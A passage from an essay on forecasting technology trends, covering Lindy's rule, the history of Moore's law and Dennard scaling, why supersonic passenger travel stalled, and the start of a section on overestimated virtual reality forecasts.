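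Gott replied that the rule works for a dog chosen at random, not for dogs chosen because they are old. Caves thinks this reply concedes the point. Across all the dogs alive on a given day, about half are in the first half of their lives, so the rule holds for a dog of unknown age. But a forecaster nearly always knows the age, and must then estimate what share of 12-year-old dogs reach 24, which depends on how long dogs live.

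Ord accepts much of this but is less critical of the rule. Guessing that each person will live as long again as they already have would be too high as often as too low, so the rule is well calibrated in that sense, though the individual guesses would be terrible. Ord also shows that the rule can be derived without assuming that we observe a trend at a random moment. Suppose a trend has a constant yearly risk of ending, but nobody knows how large the risk is. Each year the trend survives is evidence against the high values, so its expected remaining life grows with age even though the risk itself hasn't changed. This argument seems better suited to AI than Gott's, but it too stops applying once the forecaster learns something about how long comparable trends last.

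The AI Impacts sample from the first section is rough evidence of that kind. Its periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. If they ended at a constant rate, a period of any age would have about a 10% chance of ending within the next two years. That is lower than every figure in the table, but the sample contains only technologies with long records, so it probably omits short-lived trends.

Gott would not use the formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin and so are not observing it at a random moment. People who ask how long AI progress will last may not be observing it at a random moment either. If they noticed the trend because it was new, the formula will tend to predict too early an end. If they noticed it because it had already grown very large, or because someone had begun to doubt it, they may be closer to the end than a random observer would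 be. It is hard to say which applies to AI in 2026.

All exponentials become S-curves, as sceptics of AI forecasts point out, but this is true whether a trend ends next month or in 2060. Lindy's rule gives odds for each date, but the forecaster has to choose a starting point. Caves would use the rule only where no time scales can be identified, and thinks that most human activities have some. AI has several, including the years it takes to build a data centre or a chip factory. Caves adds that forecasters usually learn more by watching something develop than by refining their initial assumptions about how long it will last.

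## Why transistor scaling lasted for decades, and which parts of it stopped

Moore had more evidence for his 1965 forecast than the five points on his graph of component counts. He understood why chips with more components were cheaper, and he had checked that manufacturers could already print lines fine enough for the chips he was forecasting.

### The forecast of 1965 and the correction of 1975

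The points Moore plotted represented products of his own company. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*, which draws on research by David Laws of the Computer History Museum, identifies them as a single transistor from 1959 and chips with 7, 18, 34 and 58 components. Mollick (2006), who interviewed Moore for *Establishing Moore's Law*, a history of the forecast, reports that the newest chip was still in development when Moore plotted it.

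Moore's graph showed the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and packaging over more of them. But silicon has random defects, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one, so beyond a certain number of components the loss from discarded chips exceeds the savings. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975.

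A square inch of silicon could hold 250,000 components at the line widths already in use, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. The forecast therefore required better manufacturing, but not finer printing or new science.

Moore's forecast of ten doublings in a decade came close. He later counted nine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015). One fewer doubling would put the result at about half the forecast.

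Moore's later graph shows no chips between 1965 and 1968. He explained in 1979 that few products from those years came close to the complexity manufacturers could have achieved. Mollick infers that the missing chips would have fallen below the trend line, though he could not find their component counts. EEJournal gives counts of 125 for a 1966 Fairchild chip and an estimated 264 for a 1967 one, both almost exactly on the line. But a colleague chose those two to illustrate a talk by Moore about the trend, so they don't show whether most chips from those years fell below it.

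By 1975 Moore was less sure that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he split the growth since 1959 into its causes. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown by a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant wasting less of the chip's surface on insulation and wiring.

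Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but there was a limit to how much wasted space clever design could remove. A new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already came close to the maximum practical density, and Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, there would have been about 9.3 doublings in the 16 years since 1959 instead of 16, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980.

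Moore was right about the new rate of growth but slightly wrong about when it would start. Charge-coupled memories failed because they were too sensitive to natural background radiation, so the last gains he expected from cleverer design never arrived. Growth slowed almost at once, and chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

Halving the predicted growth rate made an enormous difference over time. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and a server chip of 2014 had over 5 billion, according to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*. That is almost exactly a doubling every two years. Doubling every year would have produced about 20 quadrillion transistors, 4 million times the actual number. Moore had offered the yearly rate for only ten years, and he lowered it in time because he was watching the causes of the trend as well as the trend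 itself.

After that, the number of transistors per chip grew more steadily than any of the factors behind it, which kept shifting. Until the mid-1990s, transistor density doubled only about every three years, and manufacturers made up the difference with bigger chips, according to *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019). Density then doubled about every 18 months for several years, and about every two years after that.

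### Why smaller transistors were better

A transistor on a chip is a switch. A voltage on one part, the gate, lets current flow through the rest. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, by Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974), presented rules for shrinking this switch, which engineers now call Dennard scaling.

The rule is to divide every dimension, and the voltage, by the same factor κ. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the consequences for a κ of 1.4, the usual step from one generation of chips to the next:

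- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so about twice as many fit on the chip.
- Each one switches in 1/κ of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
- Each switch uses 1/κ³ of the energy, or about 36%. The energy is proportional to the capacitance (the charge needed per volt) times the voltage squared. Capacitance falls by κ because the wires are shorter, and the voltage squared falls by κ².

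The power that a given area of chip uses is the number of transistors in it, times the energy per switch, times the number of switches per second:

κ² × 1/κ³ × κ = 1

So the new chip has twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat than the old one. It is also the same size, so it costs roughly the same to make. For about thirty years, chip designers could mostly increase speed without using more energy or spending more money, which designers of most machines cannot do. Moore had noticed part of this in 1965, when he wrote that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area.

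Transistors also had a lot of room to shrink before reaching physical limits. The lines on the first chips, in 1961, were about 25 micrometres wide. By 1975 they were down to 5 micrometres, about 20,000 times the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon. Moore said that year that the limits set by atoms and by the charge of the electron were still far away.

Engineers were much worse at predicting the practical limits. When the features on a chip were about 2 micrometres wide, engineers expected optical lithography, which prints circuits with light, to stop working at about 1 micrometre. The industry was still using it at 0.1 micrometres, according to a Texas Instruments engineer's account in a National Academies report. Some firms had already spent heavily on replacements they did not need.

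They were too optimistic about extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength. Rieger notes that the industry first planned it for a generation of chips that went on sale in the mid-2000s. It did not enter mass production until 2019. In the meantime, manufacturers used workarounds, such as printing one pattern in several passes. Density kept rising even though people were too pessimistic about some techniques and too optimistic about others.

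### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rules work only if the voltage shrinks in step with the transistor's dimensions. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains why the voltage could no longer keep shrinking that way.

A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get across. Lowering the threshold increases this leakage exponentially. Horowitz and colleagues give an example in which a 160-millivolt change in the threshold changes the leakage a hundredfold. Shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce the electrons' thermal energy, which depends on temperature. Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, and once the threshold is fixed, lowering the supply voltage makes the transistor slow.

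The supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to not much more than 1 volt a decade later, then nearly stopped falling. A second leak came from the layer of insulation under the gate. Current passed through the insulation once it was less than about seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Manufacturers largely fixed this leak in 2007 by using new insulating materials that could be thicker, but they had no similar fix for the threshold voltage.

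With a constant voltage, the energy per switch falls only by κ, and the sum above changes to

κ² × 1/κ × κ = κ²

Power per unit area then doubles with every generation. Chips had no room for this increase, because designers had been roughly doubling clock speeds each generation, well above the factor of 1.4 in Dennard's rules. Power per unit area had already grown 30-fold since the 1980s. By Rieger's figures, it peaked at about 100 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 70 for the filament of a household light bulb.

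Clock speeds levelled off around 2005, according to Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010). In the late 1990s they had been growing 1.8-fold every two years. A forecaster in 2000 who extended that trend for ten years would have expected a 19-fold increase, from about 1 gigahertz to 19, but most processors on sale in 2010 ran at 2 to 4 gigahertz.

This limit had been in print for three decades. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 1974 that leakage below the threshold "does not scale as desired" (quoted in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*), and Dennard co-wrote a longer account of the problem in 1995. So specialists knew what would eventually stop the trend. The date was harder to predict, because it depended on how quickly designers used up the available voltage and how much leakage they were willing to accept.

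Transistors kept shrinking, and designers found other uses for them. Two processor cores running at half speed and a lower voltage can do as much work as one at full speed while using less power, if the software can split the task between them. Designers also began to leave parts of a chip switched off much of the time to keep it from overheating.

### Who paid, and whether the forecast fulfilled itself

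Each generation of chips needed new research and new factories, and sales of earlier generations paid for them. According to Intel's *Keynote Transcript*, Moore said in a 2003 speech that the industry's revenue had grown 80-fold in 35 years, which is a doubling every five and a half years. Memory chip manufacturers, for example, introduced a chip with four times the capacity every two or three years, and demand usually exceeded what they could produce. As memory got cheaper, more people bought it, and manufacturers used the revenue to lower the price further.

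Getting a new generation of chips out on time takes coordination as well as money. A chip factory combines machines and materials from many suppliers, which all have to work together, so a lens maker who is ready two years before everyone else earns nothing from being early. In 1993 members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, produced a shared roadmap to coordinate the work. Later roadmaps assumed that manufacturers could shrink transistors about every two years. The industry dropped that assumption only in 2016, as domain-b's *Limit to smallness spells obit for Moore's law* (2016) reported.

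The roadmaps turned Moore's forecast into a schedule. The Computer History Museum, The Economist and IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* all describe Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. That description fits the later decades better than the early ones, because the first roadmap came 28 years after Moore's article, and Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone had planned a business around the 1975 forecast.

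There was also no single prophecy to fulfil, since Moore had changed the rate he predicted. Mollick measured 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. People called that Moore's law too. They applied the name to whatever rate the industry achieved, which made the forecast look more accurate than it was.

Mollick gives more of the credit to Japanese competition. Around 1980, nearly all the American manufacturers ran into trouble with a new 64-kilobit memory chip. In earlier years everyone would have waited, and the trend would have slowed. This time Japanese firms, which had caught up with the help of a government research programme, reached the market almost two years before most American firms and took it over. The American firms were late partly because they had tried to move too fast by building in techniques meant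 for the following generation. Companies could lose out to competitors by getting ahead of the usual pace as well as by falling behind it.

Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* takes the opposite view, that the trend was inherent in the technology. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing also improved exponentially, without a forecaster like Moore. This is a good argument that exponential progress doesn't need a famous forecast. But those technologies improved at quite different rates, so a shared target might still have affected how quickly and regularly chips improved.

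Setting a target did not guarantee that the industry would meet it. The industry wanted faster clocks as much as it wanted more transistors, but clock speeds stalled. It also missed its target date for extreme ultraviolet lithography by more than a decade. The forecast most likely made progress steadier by keeping suppliers on the same schedule, within limits set by physics and sales.

### Eighteen times the research effort

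The pace also became much more expensive to maintain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple accounting rule:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Bloom and colleagues used a constant growth rate of 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years expressed as a continuous rate (41% with annual compounding). They measured effort using the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. Companies such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues estimated the relevant share from the mix of each company's patents. They then divided the spending by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers it could have hired, so that rising salaries would not count as more research.

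Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. The research effort of 1971 would have doubled chip density every 36 years at 2014 productivity.

The figure of 18 is imprecise, since other ways of counting the industry's research give anything from 8 to 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Bloom and colleagues worry most that they may have missed early spending by firms that have since disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise.

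A more basic objection is that the finding depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define a constant flow of ideas as one that produces constant percentage growth, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Measured in transistors added, research became far more productive, since effort rose 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about 2-million-fold.

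It is also hard to tell how much of the extra research the industry needed. Companies with rising sales can afford bigger laboratories, and rival laboratories often duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so quickly because effort grew so quickly, and researchers used up the easier ideas sooner.

It seems very unlikely that the industry could have kept increasing transistor counts at the same pace on its 1971 budget. The straight line on the logarithmic graph depended on exponential growth in spending, which the graph left out. If budgets had stopped growing, the line would have bent even without a new physical obstacle, and no one could have predicted this from the transistor counts alone.

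### What still improves in 2026

In its 2015 roadmap, the industry predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because shrinking them further would no longer be economical, MIT Technology Review reported. This was too pessimistic, as TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese contract chipmaker, has since introduced generations called 3 nm and 2 nm. These names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor. But new generations now bring smaller gains in density than they used to, according to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*.

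Newer manufacturing processes also cost much more. Manufacturers make chips on discs of silicon called wafers, and press reports put TSMC's price at about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $30,000 for a 2 nm one. A wafer that costs 50% more has to carry 50% more transistors to keep the cost per transistor the same. The consultancy Simon-Kucher concludes that at 2 nm, smaller transistors are no longer cheaper. Some of the increase may be profit, since TSMC has few competitors and AI companies are buying heavily, so manufacturing costs have probably risen less than prices.

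Sources disagree about when transistors stopped getting cheaper. Fudzilla's *TSMC hikes wafer prices and kills cheap transistors* (2025) describes the 2 nm generation as the first major one to raise the cost per transistor. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Milind Shah of Google, which found that the cost had stopped falling with the 28 nm generation of 2012. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* partly reconciles these accounts by describing a cost that was nearly flat for years and is now rising. Yet Rieger's estimates for 2010 to 2017, which rely partly on figures from Intel, imply that the cost fell by about 30% every two years, before allowing for less efficient use of the chip. The estimates may differ because they cover different manufacturers.

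If Shah is right, this was a real break in the trend, because a flat decade is far outside the range that Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives from thirty years of transistor data.

Rising costs have also reduced the number of manufacturers. Simon-Kucher counts a dozen companies making the most advanced chips in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. The lithography machines expected in the early 2030s could cost more than $700 million each.

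For buyers, performance and electricity use matter as well as price. Rieger estimated how much general-purpose processors gained on each count in a typical two-year period:

| Period | Performance | Power efficiency | Circuits per dollar | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early 1990s | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.9× |
| 1995–2000 | 2.3× | 2.0× | 1.6× to 2.3× | 7× to 10× |
| 2010–2017 | 1.8× | 1.9× | 0.7× to 1.4× | 2.4× to 4.7× |

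The ranges allow for chip area that designers used to increase speed or had to leave switched off. Specialised processors, including the graphics chips that run AI models, probably did better than the figures in the last row.

Whether Moore's law still holds therefore depends on which version is meant. The version about density alone continues at a slower pace. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which is hard to reconcile with the latest wafer prices. Moore's original version depends even more directly on cost. Some people used the name to mean faster clocks, and that trend ended two decades ago.

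The assessment of recent progress also depends on the starting date. Progress in the 2010s was much slower than in the late 1990s but looks normal beside the 1970s and 1980s, and Rieger suspects that the fast decade was the anomaly. A forecaster who began measuring in 1995 would have had five years of excellent data, all from an unusually fast period.

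## Why supersonic passenger travel stalled

Until about 1960, each new generation of airliners was faster than the last and cheaper to run per seat. Near the speed of sound, further gains in speed no longer came with lower costs per seat. Engineers still built faster airliners, but few airlines wanted to pay for them.

### The trend as it looked in the 1960s

*Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1980) lists the cruising speeds and seat counts of typical airliners. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of how much transport each aircraft provided per hour.

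| Airliner | Introduced | Engines | Cruising speed (mph) | Seats | Seat-miles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Tri-Motor | 1926 | Piston | 115 | 12 | 1,380 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | Piston | 180 | 21 | 3,780 |
| Douglas DC-6 | 1948 | Piston | 300 | 58 | 17,400 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | Jet | 525 | 122 | 64,050 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | Jet | 575 | 405 | 232,875 |
| Concorde | 1976 | Jet with afterburners | 1,300 | 90 | 117,000 |

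Airliner cruising speed doubled about every 15 years from the Tri-Motor to the 707. A forecast extending that trend from 1958 would have predicted about 1,230 miles an hour in 1976, close to the 1,300 of Concorde, which entered service that year. The same forecast would have exceeded 13,000 miles an hour for 2026, when airliners cruise only slightly faster than the 707 did.

Military aircraft were much faster than airliners. Piston-engined aircraft raised the official speed record to 469 miles an hour in 1939, and jets raised it to 606 in 1945, 1,526 in 1959 and 2,070 in 1965. An American spy plane, the SR-71, set the current record of 2,193 in 1976. Its turbojets worked partly like ramjets at high speed, so Alexander's sequence of propellers, turbojets and ramjets is slightly too simple. Rocket planes went faster still, and the X-15 had passed 4,000 miles an hour by about 1967, when Powers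 and Power described the American airliner programme in *The Supersonic Transport*.

Aircraft had therefore already flown as fast as an airliner would at Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound. Passengers also seemed likely to want such an airliner. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* recounts that air travellers had always moved to faster aircraft when they could.

### What forecasters expected and what airlines bought

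In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, the Boeing paper mentioned in the first section, Goodmanson and Romberg (1962) made one of the more careful forecasts. They plotted airliner speeds since the 1930s and put the next point at Mach 2 or Mach 3 in 1970. They then estimated how many aircraft the airlines would need, excluding routes where noise on the ground would be a problem.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated American aviation and managed the supersonic programme, produced several estimates. Powers and Power, who worked there, gave an optimistic one. The FAA's *Aviation Forecasts, Fiscal Years 1969-1980* (1969) contains a much lower one, but it covers only American airlines. FlightGlobal reports two more from 1967, one from an airline industry conference and one from the British Aircraft Corporation, which was building Concorde with the French.

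| Forecast | Supersonic airliners expected |
|---|---|
| Goodmanson and Romberg, 1962 | 450 worldwide by 1975 |
| Industry conference, 1967 | 1,250 sold between 1972 and 1978 |
| British Aircraft Corporation, 1967 | At least 250 of its own over the same period |
| Powers and Power, about 1967 | Potential for up to 1,200 |
| FAA, 1969 | 76 in American fleets by 1980, flying only over water |

Airlines seemed to agree. Sixteen of them placed early orders for 74 Concordes. According to Airways' *Boeing's Supersonic Dreams*, 26 airlines, including some that had ordered Concordes, reserved delivery positions for the Boeing 2707, the planned American aircraft. Reserving a position committed an airline to much less than a purchase did, so these numbers were weak evidence of demand.

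The 2707 was more ambitious than Concorde. Boeing designed it to carry 300 people at 1,786 miles an hour. At that speed its skin would have reached about 500 degrees Fahrenheit, so it needed titanium instead of aluminium. Boeing had to redesign it in 1968, and Congress ended the programme in March 1971, before a prototype had flown.

The manufacturers built 16 production Concordes and a few prototypes. They sold nine to the British and French state airlines for $80 million each, then gave those airlines the unsold ones, according to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report. No American airline bought one. Fourteen Concordes carried paying passengers, from January 1976 to 2003. The only other supersonic airliner, the Soviet Tu-144, was in service only briefly.

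Some forecasts had been far more cautious. According to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, studies for the FAA raised the estimated market from between 25 and 125 aircraft to 500, and eventually to more than 800. But two other FAA-funded studies, including one by the RAND Corporation in 1962, found no direct economic case for the programme. The higher numbers suited the officials in charge, who were committed to building the aircraft.

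Boeing underestimated the 747. Many people at the company thought supersonic airliners would soon take its passengers, so Boeing made the main deck wide enough for two rows of cargo containers, expecting the plane to end up as a freighter. Joe Sutter, who led the design, had trouble getting engineers to work on the 747, but it became one of the best-selling large jets ever.

### Why speed cost so much

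Below the speed of sound, pressure waves travel ahead of an aircraft, and the air begins to move aside before the aircraft arrives. A supersonic aircraft overtakes its own pressure waves, which pile up into shock waves. Creating shock waves takes energy and adds a force called wave drag, which holds the aircraft back.

In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so

thrust = weight ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

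The lift-to-drag ratio was about 17 for a 747 and about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2, so each tonne of Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much thrust as each tonne of a 747. Jet engines become more efficient at high speed, and Concorde's turned roughly a third more of the fuel's energy into useful work than a 747's did. Concorde still burned about 1.8 times as much fuel per tonne of aircraft per mile.

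Concorde also weighed more per seat. Its designers gave it a narrow body and thin wings to reduce wave drag, which left room for only about 100 passengers. It weighed about 185 tonnes at take-off, or 1.85 tonnes per seat, compared with about 0.82 for a 747 with 405 seats. Together, the two differences imply that Concorde used about four times as much fuel per seat as the 747.

A calculation for a transatlantic flight gives a similar result. Concorde burned roughly 80 tonnes of fuel flying the approximately 3,450 miles from London to New York, and a tonne of jet fuel contains about 41 million British thermal units (Btu). *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* puts the fuel consumption of wide-body jets of the time at 2,450 Btu per seat-mile.

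Concorde: 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 tonnes per seat

Wide-body jet: 2,450 × 3,450 ÷ 41,000,000 = 0.21 tonnes per seat

If both aircraft flew 70% full, as Concorde did on its North Atlantic routes, Concorde used about 1.1 tonnes of fuel per passenger and the other aircraft about 0.3. Concorde's consumption varied with the wind and the load, but an error of 10 tonnes would only change the ratio between the two aircraft to 3.4 or 4.4.

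The need for so much fuel also limited Concorde's range. Fuel made up about half of its take-off weight, while 100 passengers and their luggage made up only about a twentieth. If the Atlantic crossing had needed 10% more fuel, the extra 8 tonnes would have displaced some 80 passengers. Concorde could reach New York from Paris or London, but it had to refuel on the way to Rio de Janeiro and could not cross the Pacific nonstop. Goodmanson and Romberg had warned that increasing the range without raising the cost per seat would require a much larger aircraft.

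Speed did save money in other ways. An aircraft that flies twice as fast can make nearly twice as many trips, so the airline gets more use out of the aircraft and its crew. But the airline still has to buy fuel for every trip. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that in 1970 a supersonic airliner would have cost 3.6 to 4 times as much to build as a comparable subsonic one. After allowing for the extra trips, its total operating costs would have been 35% to 45% higher.

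Goodmanson and Romberg calculated that flying faster than Mach 3 would hardly shorten an Atlantic crossing, because so much of the flight would be taken up by climbing, accelerating and slowing down. Night curfews at airports could also prevent an airline from fitting in another trip.

### Noise, oil and the value of an hour

The shock waves that cause wave drag also reach the ground as a sonic boom. Powers and Power explain that the boom follows an aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, not just when it breaks the sound barrier, so everyone near the flight path hears it. Heavier aircraft make louder booms, so fighter planes were a poor guide to how loud an airliner's boom would be.

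The FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms in 1964 with 1,253 supersonic flights over Oklahoma City, which caused about eight booms a day. Powers and Power thought people would get used to them, just as they had with backfiring cars. Goodmanson and Romberg had more realistically expected an airliner's boom to break some windows even from cruising altitude, and thought supersonic flights across the United States "extremely doubtful". *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 after surveys found that people considered it too noisy.

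The price of crude oil roughly quadrupled between 1973 and 1974. Based on the figures above, each $100 rise in the price of a tonne of fuel added about $114 to the cost of flying a passenger across the Atlantic on Concorde, and about $29 on a wide-body jet.

Most travellers would not pay much to arrive sooner. A 1978 analysis that the Office of Technology Assessment cites estimated what people would pay to save an hour of flying, based on their choices between propeller aircraft and jets around 1960 and between jets and Concorde in the 1970s. Business travellers would pay about 2.6 times their hourly income, and other travellers 1.3 times. The average American wage in 1978 was about $6 an hour, but a supersonic ticket that cost $400 more and saved four hours would attract only business travellers who earned over $38 an hour and tourists who earned over $77.

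Wide-body jets put Concorde at a greater disadvantage every year. A 747 flew at less than half of Concorde's speed but produced twice as many seat-miles per hour (see the first table). Airlines had always bought faster aircraft partly because each one could carry more people in a day, and by 1970 a bigger aircraft did this more cheaply. Seat-miles per hour, which mattered more to airlines' costs than speed did, kept rising for another decade after speed stopped rising.

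### Which limits were decisive

FlightGlobal stresses environmental pressure and the oil crises, which few people could have predicted in 1967. But Congress cancelled the American aircraft in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA, the leading American international airlines, gave up their Concorde options in January 1973. The overland ban came only that spring, and the oil crisis that autumn. Still, protests about noise had influenced Congress, and airlines could see that a ban was likely.

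The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued in 2016 that the ban on supersonic flight over land was the reason there was no supersonic industry. Access to land routes would have helped, since manufacturers could have spread the cost of development over more aircraft. But Goodmanson and Romberg had already excluded the noisiest routes when they forecast 450 aircraft, and the FAA had assumed flights only over water when it forecast 76 for American airlines. Both forecasts were still far too high, so the loss of the land routes can't explain their errors.

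Cost explains them better. Goodmanson and Romberg pointed out that, with one exception, every successful new airliner had lowered the cost per seat-mile. They expected supersonic airliners to do the same and to earn airlines a better return than subsonic jets. If they had been right, the North Atlantic alone might have supported a substantial fleet. But in the 1950s, British engineers had already estimated that an early, slower design would cost five times as much to operate as a subsonic jet.

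High costs also prevented the kind of progress that kept transistors improving. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if better technology cut supersonic fares by 10%, sales would rise from 100 aircraft to about 175, and the savings from building more would bring the total fare cut to 17%. Chip makers benefited for decades as lower prices and higher sales reinforced each other, but Concorde's high costs limited its sales. Its development budget grew from $400 million in 1965 to $3.25 billion. Including production losses, the programme cost more than $4 billion, or about $250 million for each of the 16 aircraft. With few buyers, there was no money for an improved model, and the airlines flew a 1960s design until 2003.

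The oil crisis probably removed the best chance of recovery. Supersonic aircraft were getting cheaper to build relative to subsonic ones, but more expensive fuel widened the gap in running costs. The ban did its greatest damage by shrinking the market for any successor. Neither the fuel price nor the ban was a physical limit, and a forecaster could not have found either in a graph of speeds. The information was available elsewhere, though. Goodmanson and Romberg discussed drag, fuel, range and noise at length, and correctly predicted the trouble over land. Their main mistake was misjudging the combined effect of these problems.

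### The revival, as of late 2026

Since 2025, companies and regulators have been working on the noise problem again. In January of that year, the XB-1, a small test aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic, broke the sound barrier. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that it also achieved "Mach cutoff", in which the boom bends upwards before anyone hears it. This can happen when an aircraft flies only slightly faster than sound, because sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above. Powers and Power mentioned this effect in the 1960s. An airliner relying on it over land would have to fly at low supersonic speeds, so it would save much less time than Concorde did over the ocean.

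In June 2025 a US executive order directed the FAA to replace the overland ban with noise limits. The FAA proposed such a rule on June 30, 2026, and the order calls for final noise standards by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). NASA is testing a different solution with the X-59, a research aircraft shaped to soften the boom. It had made 25 flights by early September 2026 and was moving on to noise measurements (AirPro News, 2026, *NASA X-59 Completes 25th Flight, Enters Acoustic Validation*).

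Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is less certain. The company had aimed for 2029, but in October 2026 the head of United Airlines, one of its first customers, said Overture would miss that date (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). In November Boom ran the core of its new engine for the first time. It will also use this core in gas turbines that power AI data centres (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026). Turbine sales could help pay for the airliner, or they could become the company's main business.

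Earlier hopes of a revival give some reason for caution. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment thought a successful second-generation supersonic aircraft could sell about 400 units between 1990 and 2010. In 1999 NASA dropped its programme for such an aircraft. Around 2001 the business jet maker Gulfstream predicted a market for up to 400 supersonic models, but none has entered service.

The break in supersonic service has lasted 23 years. Lindy's rule would put the chance of it ending within the next ten years at 30%. A legal route over land would raise that estimate, but it would be lower for an airliner with no finished engine and a slipping schedule. Supersonic flight also still carries a fuel penalty, although engines and materials have improved since Concorde.

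Even if Overture succeeds, it will not restore the old trend. Boom plans for it to cruise at Mach 1.7 (about 1,100 miles an hour), which is slower than Concorde and less than a tenth of the speed on the 1958 trend line.

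## Why consumer virtual reality fell short of its forecasts

Virtual reality headsets, unlike Concorde, mostly got cheaper as they improved. Forecasters in the mid-2010s expected this, but they overestimated how many people would want one.

Virtual reality (VR) shows the wearer a computer-generated scene that shifts as the head turns. Companies first tried to sell it to the public in the early 1990s, mostly as arcade machines. Nintendo released the Virtual Boy, a home device, in 1995 and dropped it within about a year. Displays were coarse and slow to respond, and interest faded. A second wave began in 2012, when the American start-up Oculus raised $2.4 million from the public to develop a headset. Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to buy Oculus two years later for about $2 billion, and Sony, Samsung and HTC soon released their own headsets.

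### What forecasters expected

In January 2016, about two months before Oculus's first consumer headset went on sale, the investment bank Goldman Sachs published three scenarios for the 2025 market in VR and augmented reality (AR), which adds images to the wearer's view of the real world. In the middle scenario, companies would ship 125 million headsets a year, and the market would be worth $80 billion, with $45 billion from headsets and $35 billion from software. The market would be worth $23 billion in the slowest scenario and $182 billion in the fastest. The news article *Virtual reality will be bigger than the TV business in 10 years* (O'Rourke, 2016) reported the fastest scenario's $110 billion in headset sales as the bank's prediction.

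The market research firm IDC's *Worldwide augmented and virtual reality headset market expected to grow* (2017) put shipments at 10.1 million in 2016 and forecast nearly ten times as many in 2021. The consultancy Deloitte's *Virtual reality (VR)* (2016) was more cautious, calling VR "a billion dollar niche" and giving figures only for the coming year.

| Forecast | What it counted | Forecast | Outcome |
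|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2016 | VR and AR headsets shipped in 2025 | 125 million | 3.9 to 5.5 million |
| Goldman Sachs, 2016 | Consumer software revenue in 2025 | $21 billion | $0.9 billion (2024) |
| IDC, 2017 | VR and AR headsets shipped in 2021 | 99.4 million | 11.2 million |
| Deloitte, 2016 | VR headsets sold in 2016 | 2.5 million | Probably about 4 million |

Manufacturers rarely publish unit sales, so the outcomes are estimates too. The lower figure for 2025 is calculated from growth rates in IDC's *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum* (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025). The higher one is calculated from a forecast by Omdia, a rival firm, that the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. Neither includes smart glasses, which would bring IDC's total to 14.5 million, still less than an eighth of Goldman's number.

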